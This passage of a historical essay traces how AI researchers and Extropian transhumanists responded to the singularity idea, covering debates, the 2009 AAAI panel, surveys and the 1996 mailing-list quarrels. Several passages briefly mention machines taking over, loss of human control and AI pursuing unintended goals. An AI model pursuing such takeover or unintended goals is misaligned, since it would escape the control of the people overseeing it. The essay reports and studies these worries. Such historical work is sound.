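Holland also said that predictions thirty years ahead always fail unless a strong theory supports them. He doubted the timetable as much as many of the idea's opponents did, but he did not think machine intelligence was impossible.

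Koza estimated that the brain has about 10<sup>12</sup> connections, each of which can act about a thousand times a second, for a total of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. This was ten times Moravec's figure and a hundredth of the one the Extropians had used. Koza called one second's worth of these operations a "brain-second". His programs, which improve by a kind of artificial evolution, had begun to match human designers when he gave them between one and three brain-seconds of computing. Evolving a whole mind would evidently take vastly more. Kurzweil replied that once a program has learned something, people can copy it, so the learning has to be done only once.

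Moravec described a gradual development in which no machine suddenly woke up. In a partial transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he compared a machine with 1,000 MIPS to a guppy. He thought this was enough for a vacuum cleaner that would map a house and clean it unattended, and he planned to have one before 2010. After that, a first generation of robots would have the abilities of a lizard, and a second would learn from experience like a mouse. A third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world, and a fourth would reason about abstract matters. The sequence would take thirty or forty years.

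Hofstadter chaired the debate without clearly taking a side. He showed a cartoon in which a frog hopped onto land while one fish asked another how anything could breathe out of water. A matching cartoon showed a scientist who doubted that a device could think. He praised the composer David Cope's program, which had written music that listeners took for human work. He also described two ways technology might ruin the planet. In the "High IQ" route, intelligent machines take over, and in the "Low IQ" route, tiny self-copying machines consume everything.

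He told the audience that he had stacked the panel by not inviting anyone who thought that intelligence requires a living brain, because he wanted to discuss what thinking machines would do rather than whether they could exist. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. But the institute promoted nanotechnology and Merkle was affiliated with it, so its praise was not impartial.

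Later in 2000, Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on whether computers would help or hinder a good world in 2050. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* described most of the speakers as true believers who disagreed mainly about whether machines smarter than people would obey or destroy them. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and a Nobel laureate in economics, also spoke. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion. Some serious AI researchers evidently did make such predictions, but the organisers had chosen the speakers, as at Stanford, so they may not have been typical of the field.

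### Summits and a special issue

Some researchers stayed undecided. Benjamin Kuipers, who studied robotics and reasoning at the University of Texas, told the Los Angeles Times in 1999 that people should perhaps know about such dangers the way they know not to touch a hot stove. In *What about the Singularity?* (BJK, 2006), he imagined people in 2050 laughing at the worry, as they now laugh at the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but he added "But perhaps not."

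The Singularity Institute also invited mainstream researchers to its annual summits, which began at Stanford in May 2006. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, mostly described Stanley, his team's driverless car, which had won a race across the desert. *Is the singularity near?* (2006) reports that he said little about the singularity itself. Hofstadter doubted the short timescales and the promises of immortality. But *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* recounts that he also worried that mainstream scientists weren't examining the central ideas or producing serious arguments against them.

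In an interview quoted in *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn’t doing everything*, Hofstadter compared Kurzweil's and Moravec's books to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell which was which. He still thought both men were smart and that it was worth separating the good ideas from the bad. He had left the singularity out of his own book partly because, he said, it "sort of disgusts me". He answered the charge of pessimism in a passage reproduced in *Hofstadter on AI*, writing that Kurzweil's optimism about machines was "a deeply pessimistic view of the nature of the human mind".

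At the 2007 summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, objected that world output had grown at a steady 1.6% a year for a century and that life expectancy wasn't accelerating either, Reason (2007) reported. Kurzweil answered that he was generally talking about information technology, and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, while a far better machine cost $1,149 thirty years later. Measured output does understate how much computers have improved, but that improvement doesn't show that the whole economy is accelerating.

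*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional society for engineers, devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity. The editors said in a press release (Nanowerk, 2008) that they had invited half a dozen people to write about the idea "in all its loopy glory", and that most of them were not on record for or against it. *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) lists Vinge, Brooks, Hofstadter and Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, among the contributors.

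The responses were mostly dismissive. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, an introduction in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine's editor Glenn Zorpette wrote of "the creed of the singularitarians" and their wish to escape death by uploading their minds. The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the habit of extending exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Richard Jones, a physicist who studied nanotechnology, contributed an article titled "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", which he mentioned in his blog post *Coming soon (or not)*.

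But the contributors did not all reject machine intelligence. Brooks, a leading roboticist, rejected the idea that a machine would suddenly come to life, but he expected machines to become gradually more intelligent from one generation to the next. According to the press office's summary of his introduction, Zorpette predicted that a machine would one day "blink into consciousness", but he objected to the hope of living forever.

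### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, came closest to an official response. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Thrun, the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. AAAI asked them to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and cited Good and Vinge as sources of the concern.

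The panel worked in three groups, which Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described in an interim report that August:

| Group | Chair | What it discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns and control | David McAllester | Popular hopes and fears about the long-term results of AI research |
| Shorter-term challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and use by criminals and hostile governments |
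| Ethical and legal issues | David Waltz | Liability for machines' decisions, medical and military uses, and machines that seem to have feelings |

After several months of email and phone calls, members met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in late February 2009. AAAI's group photograph shows nineteen of them. They chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman said the comparison was limited. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had already halted some experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own researchers openly found a little disappointing. Some panelists thought the people who felt any urgency were non-experts, who had read Kurzweil's book or heard about the film based on it.

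The first group reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer-term problems.

The same group also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some panelists recommended defining "intelligence explosion" better and distinguishing its possible forms, since technical work could show how likely and how risky each was. This fits awkwardly with the plan to reassure the public. A person can sensibly doubt a vague prediction, but it's hard to say how unlikely something is before agreeing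 on what it is. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability and did not explain why the scientists were comfortable.

The other two groups worried more about people misusing or misunderstanding machines than about machines surpassing people. One imagined malicious software that would study its victims for a long time and then secretly act against them. The other asked what it would mean for a machine to appear to care about someone when it felt nothing.

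Horvitz, then president of AAAI, explained his motives in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (July 2009). He felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement, because technologists and worried members of the public were becoming more vocal. He said that technologists were "replacing religion", and that their ideas were "resonating in some ways with the same idea of the Rapture". Novelists and journalists had been making this comparison for a decade.

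According to The New York Times, the researchers at Asilomar generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and of intelligence arising spontaneously from the Internet. They were much more concerned about crime, lost jobs and robots that could kill without human control. The article's headline gave little sign that the panel found the most radical fears unlikely. The meeting changed Mitchell's mind somewhat. He arrived very optimistic and thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, but left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the amount of personal data that computers were collecting.

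### Counting the replies to Chalmers

Chalmers's 2010 article gave the subject a hearing in an academic journal. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed it with 26 articles in reply. Chalmers then sorted them by whether their authors thought a singularity likely, with some counts approximate, and listed eight AI researchers among the contributors:

| Attitude | All articles | Articles by AI researchers |
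|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedly in favour | About 4 | 3 (Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber) |
| Leaning that way, or sympathetic | About 11 | 3 (Goertzel, Shanahan, Yampolskiy) |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | None |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | About 7 | 2 (Aleksander, McDermott) |

These numbers add up to 25 because Chalmers did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. "In favour" here means thinking the event likely, not wanting it. Heylighen, who had spent years arguing for a global brain, was one of the seven complete sceptics.

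The tally is not a poll, because the contributors were people with something to say on the subject. Uziel Awret, the guest editor, explains in his introduction to the first set of replies that some articles were invited and others submitted (Awret (2012), in *Introduction*). Several contributors, including Bostrom, Goertzel and Kurzweil, were leading transhumanists. But the table shows that by 2012 a researcher could defend the idea in an academic journal, and that some with no ties to the Extropians did.

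Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber both worked on the mathematics of ideal intelligence, building on Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a measure of intelligence. They imagined testing an agent in every environment a computer could simulate and adding up the rewards it could expect to earn, with each environment weighted by 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple environments therefore count most. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program, but the measure gives "more intelligent" a definite meaning, which the Extropians never did. In his reply to Chalmers, Hutter supported a speed explosion but, like some of the AAAI panelists, thought that an intelligence explosion needed a clearer definition.

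In 2003, Schmidhuber had designed a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will serve its goals better. This is a precise version of what Yudkowsky called seed AI, though it is not guaranteed to find useful proofs in a reasonable time.

By Chalmers's count, only three of the seven complete sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail: McDermott, the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. McDermott also thought people should worry about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war instead, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought they should worry about society's dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think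 about the environment.

### The first surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013:

| Group | Asked | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
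| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Total | 549 | 170 | 31% |

They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years after that. The median estimate was 10% for two years, with a mean of 19%, and 75% for thirty years. The most cited authors were more doubtful, with medians of 5% and 50%. Most respondents therefore doubted a sudden jump, but they doubted superintelligence itself less. The overall results lean towards enthusiasts, because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences on general intelligence.

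In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader sample, writing to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. About one in five (352) answered. The survey used a more demanding starting point, the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was again a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of that point.

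Respondents were more receptive to the general argument for an intelligence explosion. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Twelve per cent considered the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct and 17% "likely", while 21% put its chances at about even, 24% thought it "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". The two results are compatible because faster technological progress over five years is a less specific claim than vastly superhuman machines within two.

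Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that highly capable machines might pursue goals their makers had not intended. Seventy per cent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

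## Why did many researchers dismiss it?

The surveys measured how much AI researchers doubted a sudden jump to superintelligence, but they came decades after most of the silence and did not explain it. None of the five common explanations covers the whole period. Researchers had technical doubts, but few wrote them down. The religious tone made the idea easy to dismiss, but researchers were also unenthusiastic about versions without it. Researchers' memory of the field's failed forecasts and their concern for its reputation explain more, but neither accounts well for the lack of response to Good in 1965.

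| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Technical disagreement | Sceptics name the step they reject and give their reasons |
| Memory of failed promises | Caution begins after the failures and is strongest among those who lived through them |
| Nothing to work on | Researchers ignore the idea, and respond once someone offers a paper or a result |
| Standing and funding | Researchers are stricter in public than in private, and hardest on claims that outsiders might confuse with their own |
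| Religious tone | Sober versions get a better hearing than extravagant ones |

### Technical disagreement

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made one of the few detailed attempts to refute Chalmers's argument. In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) first argued that a series of machines can keep improving without ever passing a certain level, if the gains shrink quickly enough. Chalmers replied that his definitions already excluded this, because each machine in his series is more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers the formal point but leaves open whether anyone could build such a series.

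Chalmers's argument for superintelligence relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. He thought the argument might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 replies concentrated on it.

A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a comparison that shows how the thesis might fail. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" who taught better than any existing teacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably turn out pupils who teach 10% better, and every pupil has a human brain with limited capacity. A defender of Good can answer that machine designers may change the "brain" itself, but would still have to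 show that the gains don't shrink.

McDermott's other main objection came from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Chalmers had argued that people would get from human-level machines to better ones by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. In a companion note, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), McDermott claimed that no such method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

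The essayist Gwern, discussing this kind of argument in general, contrasts two tasks. Sorting a list twice as long takes only a little more than twice the time. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities becomes unmanageable as cities are added. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, but twenty allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but no known method stays fast for every large case. In McDermott's formal version of the argument, each improved program must quickly solve every case of some problem of this kind, and the cases get larger from one program to the next. If P and NP differ, no method can keep producing such programs.

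Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both at the Singularity Institute, agreed that P and NP probably differ, but answered that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. People cannot find the shortest route through thousands of cities either, so a machine that quickly found very good routes would be far ahead of them. Muehlhauser sent this answer to McDermott and reported that McDermott accepted it. Their answer addressed only the argument from complexity, and McDermott could still object that nobody had shown any actual method to be extendible enough.

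Selmer Bringsjord's objection had the same weakness. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within that limit, so a machine could also stay within it and still be far more intelligent than Einstein. Both objections required a superintelligence to pass a mathematical limit, when it would only need to be much more intelligent than people.

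Experts still disagree about how the gains from self-improvement would grow. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea rests on poorly supported growth assumptions, while Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds some evidence that feedback could outrun diminishing returns. So a well-informed researcher could reasonably have doubted an intelligence explosion at any time since 1965. But McDermott published his reply 47 years after Good's paper, and only two other outright sceptics in the same collection engaged with the argument in detail. If technical objections were the main cause of the earlier silence, most of the people who held them did not voice them.

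### The forecasts that failed

AI researchers had made large promises of their own, many of which Muehlhauser (2016) traced to their original sources. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Moravec recalled that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

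Later retellings made the promises sound worse. In the same passage as his forecast, Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. The most notorious forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined the Stanford robot Shakey exploring the moon for months, though the robot could hardly get down a straight corridor. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of expert opinion. In it, 27% said computers would reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% said it would take twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty.

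Still, false claims about AI embarrassed researchers. Seymour Papert, who defended the field against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recalled hearing that there was no point in clearing Simon of making such claims, because others in the field had made them.

Some funding also disappeared. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation of general scientific texts was not in sight, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The main American military funder also spent less on AI from about that time.

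In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disagrees with the many histories that call the 1970s the first "AI winter". Membership of SIGART, the AI group of a leading society for computer scientists, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to his slides. In an interview summarised by TWiT, a podcast network, he said the story of a 1970s winter came mainly from a few privileged laboratories that had lost easy government money. He argues in a later column for the same publication that the real winter followed the 1980s boom in "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. It lasted about two decades, so the Extropians' busiest years fell in the middle of it.

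Researchers had expected that second disappointment. McDermott chaired a panel in 1984 that introduced the phrase "AI winter", and he told his colleagues to prevent one by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He had already urged discipline in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which attacked "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities that the programmer hopes they have. Labelling a routine UNDERSTAND does not show that it understands anything, but the label may convince readers and the programmer that it does. McDermott suggested a meaningless label such as G0034, so that only the routine's behaviour could convince them. He also made fun of researchers who list the faults of a program's first version and then behave as if they had already written the second. Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of the article that McDermott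 admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

A researcher with this training would be wary of a superintelligence that "wakes up". The phrase names an ability in the same wishful way, and in 1996 there wasn't even a program for it to describe.

The timing of published forecasts partly fits the explanation that researchers dismissed the idea because of what they remembered. Muehlhauser studied 65 forecasts of human-level AI or something like it, only three of which date from between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec, and the third was by David Waltz, who later chaired one of the groups on the AAAI panel. Eighteen of the 65 came from the circle of futurists that formed on the mailing lists of the 1990s, so forecasting had largely passed from AI's founders to outsiders. Contractors working with the former Singularity Institute collected the forecasts and may have missed some by people they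 didn't know.

But memories of the field's failures cannot explain how researchers received Good's paper. It appeared in 1965, when the field's optimism was near its height and eight years before Lighthill's report. And not everyone who lived through the failures became cautious. Minsky and Simon were still discussing superhuman machines in the 1990s and after.

A run of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust the next date, but a weaker reason to reject Good's argument, which concerns what would happen *after* someone built a machine that could design machines. Nobody had built one, so the argument was untested. Similarly, when Igor Aleksander objected that human-level AI was still far off, Chalmers replied that this counted against forecasts of a few years, perhaps even decades, but hardly against his own forecast of centuries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett did not separate the idea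 from the failed forecasts in an essay for Edge. He wrote that the singularity had "the earmarks of an urban legend" and that, after decades of AI hype, one might expect people to take it for a parody.

### Nothing to work on

In 1996, a researcher who found the intelligence explosion plausible could still do very little about it. There was no program to run and hardly any theory to extend, and the best discussion was on a mailing list, where it was hard to find. A busy scientist could easily agree that the idea was interesting and then return to existing work in a field such as computer vision.

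If this explanation is right, researchers should have ignored the idea rather than attacked it, and for most of the period they did. A proper paper should also have drawn replies, as Chalmers's did. But Good had published a proper paper too, and it changed little, probably because there was nothing to test. Jürgen Schmidhuber had an exact design for a self-improving program, but Chalmers hesitated to rely on it because actual programs lagged so far behind the theory.

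Ignoring a claim to save time is different from judging it false. If one in a hundred of the grand theories emailed to a scientist is correct, and each takes a day to check, it is sensible to leave them all unread, but that isn't evidence against the correct one. It may also be a mistake for the field, because if every scientist skips the same idea, nobody checks it. Chalmers wanted a hundred people to study the singularity, which would have guarded against that.

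Later readers can also take a lack of response to mean that experts had found an idea wrong. AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus's 1965 critique of their field, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser read it half a century later and found it largely correct, but he admitted that had he read it in 1965, he might have decided Dreyfus must be wrong in some technical way, just because the experts seemed unimpressed. Someone in the 1990s could have drawn the same conclusion about Good from the lack of response to his work.

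### The border of respectability

Thomas Gieryn, the sociologist on Hofstadter's 1999 panel, had studied how scientists decide what to exclude from science. Philosophers had long looked for a general rule that separates science from other activities. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Gieryn instead treated the separation as a practical problem for scientists. By drawing this boundary, they gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. He called this activity "boundary-work".

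One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted public support for science. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and dealt with facts when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were fair, but he chose between them according to the rival he had in mind.

AI researchers also had rivals on two sides. They could distinguish themselves from ordinary programmers by their ambition to make machines think, and from futurists by their steady progress on useful tasks. McCarthy and his colleagues had included the larger ambition in their 1955 funding application, which proposed to find out how machines could use language, solve problems reserved for humans "and improve themselves". Self-improving machines were thus part of AI's founding programme, but by the 1990s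 they were discussed mostly on mailing lists. Researchers seem to have redrawn the field's boundary to suit its needs, although they may also have dropped the goal because they had learned how hard it was.

Better evidence comes from differences between what researchers said in public and in private. In 1976, McDermott wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He said its researchers responded in public by "folding the cloak of Science about us", while privately taking pride in exploring weird ideas, "because pursuing them is the only way to make progress". He was describing the 1970s, but a field used to protecting its respectability in this way would have had good reason to keep its distance from the Extropians, who expressed some of its own founders' hopes in much wilder language.

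Weaker evidence of the same thing appears after 2009. The AAAI panel's message to the public sounded more dismissive than the answers the most cited AI authors later gave to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. The two groups considered different questions, so the contrast proves little, but it suggests that the public message concealed a wide range of opinion.

The treatment of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is more revealing. The phrase means a machine that can do the full range of mental tasks people can, and it has no religious meaning. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2002. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says he wanted a name for "the old dream of AI" at a time when most programs did a single job, such as playing poker.

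*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), published in MIT Technology Review, includes several researchers' memories of that period. Legg had told Heaven in about 2020, "Talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the lunatic fringe". Even in 2010, when Legg and his partners started DeepMind, they met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that AGI used to be a dirty word. Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel, said he had thought the idea was loony.

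It is fairly clear that the stigma existed. Successful founders may enjoy remembering that everyone once laughed at them, but Ng, who was one of the people laughing, and Heaven, whose title shows that he is critical of the idea, describe the stigma too. Their accounts don't make clear whether people dismissed the idea to protect the field's reputation or because they thought the goal was hopeless, and many probably had both reasons.

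Boundary-work can be honest, and scientists may draw the line between science and non-science in the right place. Astronomers protect their reputation when they refuse to share a conference with astrologers, and they are also right that astrology is false. If a scientist benefits from rejecting a claim, that is a reason to examine the claim oneself, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

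### Tone, standing and timing

Tone certainly mattered to some critics. Horvitz heard echoes of the Rapture, and Hofstadter said that the subject disgusted him. Chalmers suspected that its "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off. To find out how much difference tone made, one can compare cases in which tone and standing varied separately:

| Case | Tone | Standing in AI | Reception among researchers |
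|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Mostly sober | An eminent statistician, though not an AI researcher | Little response for decades |
| Moravec, from 1988 | Extravagant | A roboticist at Carnegie Mellon | A wide hearing and much disagreement |
| Most Extropians, 1990s | Extravagant | None | Mostly silence, then ridicule |
| Legg and Goertzel, 2000s | A dry name for a large ambition | Slight | Eye-rolling |
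| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Sober | An Oxford philosopher | Wide attention and much criticism |

Good's case shows that researchers could ignore the idea even when it was presented without religious language. His paper opened with the dramatic claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. But he argued step by step, cited his sources and had a reputation that few of the Extropians could match.

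Moravec told people that robots would leave them behind, yet he kept his post at a leading robotics institute. Chalmers read *Mind Children* as a student and later listed Moravec among the few academics who had taken up the subject. Standing could evidently help an extravagant writer get a hearing, but it didn't ensure agreement, as Hofstadter's remark about food and dog excrement showed. Moravec's position wasn't his only advantage over the Extropians, since he also gave estimates that others could check. Good's position helped him little, perhaps because he was a visitor to the field and had no robots to show.

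After 2014 the idea received much more attention. Transhumanists had by then adopted a more sober vocabulary, and Goertzel told Heaven that Bostrom's book had presented Yudkowsky's concepts "in a very acceptable way". Stuart Russell, a co-author of AI's best-known textbook, had begun to speak publicly about the dangers in 2013. In another instance of boundary-work, some machine-learning researchers still dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and treated Russell as old-school.

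But AI was also changing in the same years. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and AlphaGo's victory followed in 2016. People may have paid attention to Bostrom's book because he wrote calmly, or because machines had suddenly become impressive. Elon Musk and Bill Gates also endorsed it, which makes the reason even harder to identify.

Two other comparisons suggest that the machines mattered more than the tone. Chalmers's article was at least as sober as Bostrom's book, but it appeared in 2010, before the breakthroughs, and reached mainly philosophers and people who already cared about the subject. This comparison is imperfect, because few people outside universities would read a journal article. The later history is stronger evidence. When Microsoft researchers tried out the language model GPT-4 in 2023, it worked better than many of their colleagues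 had expected, and Goertzel thought this was when AGI "genuinely started to seem more plausible". By then the tone was becoming less sober, and Sutskever reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI's meetings, but interest in the subject kept growing.

Some people who studied superintelligence stayed cautious about discussing it for longer than others did. Katja Grace, who had surveyed the field in 2016, told Heaven in 2025 that she had thought of it as something "you definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously". She had recently noticed that the heads of technology companies were talking about it in public and apparently planned to build it.

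## How did transhumanists police their own language?

Transhumanists were objecting to religious talk about the singularity before most AI researchers had noticed it. On the Extropians' list they mocked it, told the people writing it to do something practical, and asked for explicit models. Later, some of the same people stopped using the word "singularity". Most of this changed what people wrote more than what they believed. The requests for models did the most to change the claims, but the models took years to appear and did not always support the sceptics.

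| Method | Main example | Effect on wording | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | Calling the singularity "the Rapture" in 1996 | Small: Yudkowsky was still writing of "the Apotheosis" in 1999 | None that anyone reported |
| Demands for practical work | Complaints that members were waiting for machines to solve everything | Writers put more stress on effort and choice | Yudkowsky agreed that the idea could make people passive, but not that it was wrong |
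| Demands for models | Hanson's debate in 1998 | More exact terms | Vinge and Yudkowsky narrowed some claims |
| Renaming | "Superintelligence" in place of "singularity" | Large | Small |

### A letter to the untutored

The quarrel of December 1996 grew out of an advertising campaign. In late November, Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, asked the list to help write a standard letter introducing outsiders to the singularity. Finney quoted the plan on 30 November. The letter was to be titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." Yudkowsky explained that the date would make the matter urgent and the last four words would separate it from "tired doomsday memes", such as the greenhouse effect, and from religious ones. ("Meme" is Dawkins's term for an idea that spreads by copying from mind to mind.) Yudkowsky was already policing the religious overtones, but for marketing reasons. The outline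 still ended with the claims that the singularity gave life an interim meaning and that history was about to end.

Finney doubted much of it. He thought AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s, and that it would be very hard to build a molecular assembler, the basic machine of nanotechnology, without already having one. He added that nobody can promise life after the singularity will be more meaningful if nobody can understand it. Yudkowsky answered eighty minutes later that he wanted help with the order of the points, not the points themselves. The "sole goal" was for the idea to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP!" He wanted the letter to avoid mentioning Extropians, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

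Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, replied that some members found the strong idea of the singularity "more cultish than general extropianism". Yudkowsky answered that this was "MEMETIC ENGINEERING", not philosophy. Sullivan pointed out that the readers most worth persuading would notice a silly extension of Moore's law and distrust everything after it. Sullivan also confessed to a "cognitive flaw", a bias toward truth and honesty. Another worry was whom the letter might recruit, since Sullivan thought Nazi scientists who set off a singularity would probably kill everyone else.

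When another member brought up Hitler's propaganda as a model of an idea that spread, Yudkowsky promised to keep self-righteousness out of the letter, "even if it means the meme will not survive". But in the next sentence he allowed himself a small dose of it as a sort of vaccine, in case the idea became self-righteous anyway.

### "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!"

In a separate thread about freezing the dead, Yudkowsky had written that repairing a frozen patient's body would cost nothing, because it would happen after the singularity, when everything would be effectively free. On the morning of 2 December, Sandberg responded with what he called his "bi-monthly reaction: I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!"

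Sandberg complained of "singularity-worship" on the list. He said many Extropians saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself", when it was only a neat idea of Vinge's that fitted some of the trends. He thought it had no more real support than Marx's prediction that a dictatorship of the proletariat, or workers' rule, was inevitable. If there was more, he wanted to see "a well-researched paper about it". He also distinguished repairing frozen cells from reaching a singularity, which he thought Yudkowsky had conflated. Repairing the cells would be very hard, but people could estimate from known science what it would take, which nobody could do for a singularity. He ended by urging members to tend their "memetic garden" before the weeds took over, and signed off with his usual "Towards Ascension!"

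A few hours earlier, Burkhead (1996) had borrowed Yudkowsky's capitals for the title of *THIS IS NOT PHILOSOPHY! THIS IS*, in which he complained of being "among believers who want to propagate their meme". He also blamed the medium. With 50 to 100 messages a day, he wrote, presenting an argument of several steps was "like trying to hold water in a sieve", and members forgot even the good ideas within weeks. He believed he could prove that AI was an illusion and that there would be no singularity, but said the list was not the place to do it, which left his claim as unsupported as the believers' claims. Instead he challenged Michael Lorrey to a race to build a "nanobattery" before Lorrey could build a new kind of spacecraft drive, and wrote that in the meantime "we should work, not yak."

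Burkhead did not object to religion as such. In an earlier message, apparently his but signed only "Lyle", he had praised the Christian mathematicians of Europe and said that whoever brought about the singularity would know that the idea "has its roots in the Bible".

Around noon, Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, expressed distress at how far "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list, a joke that novelists and journalists would later make many times. Forste had always disliked hearing people dismiss ideas as science fiction, but now felt like doing it, because people disagreed about what the singularity was and when it would happen, and even those who agreed on its meaning disagreed about whether it would be good. Forste asked how many subscribers worked on free software, such as the operating system Linux, and suggested that a project for exchanging and improving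 parts of such software might matter more to the evolution of computing.

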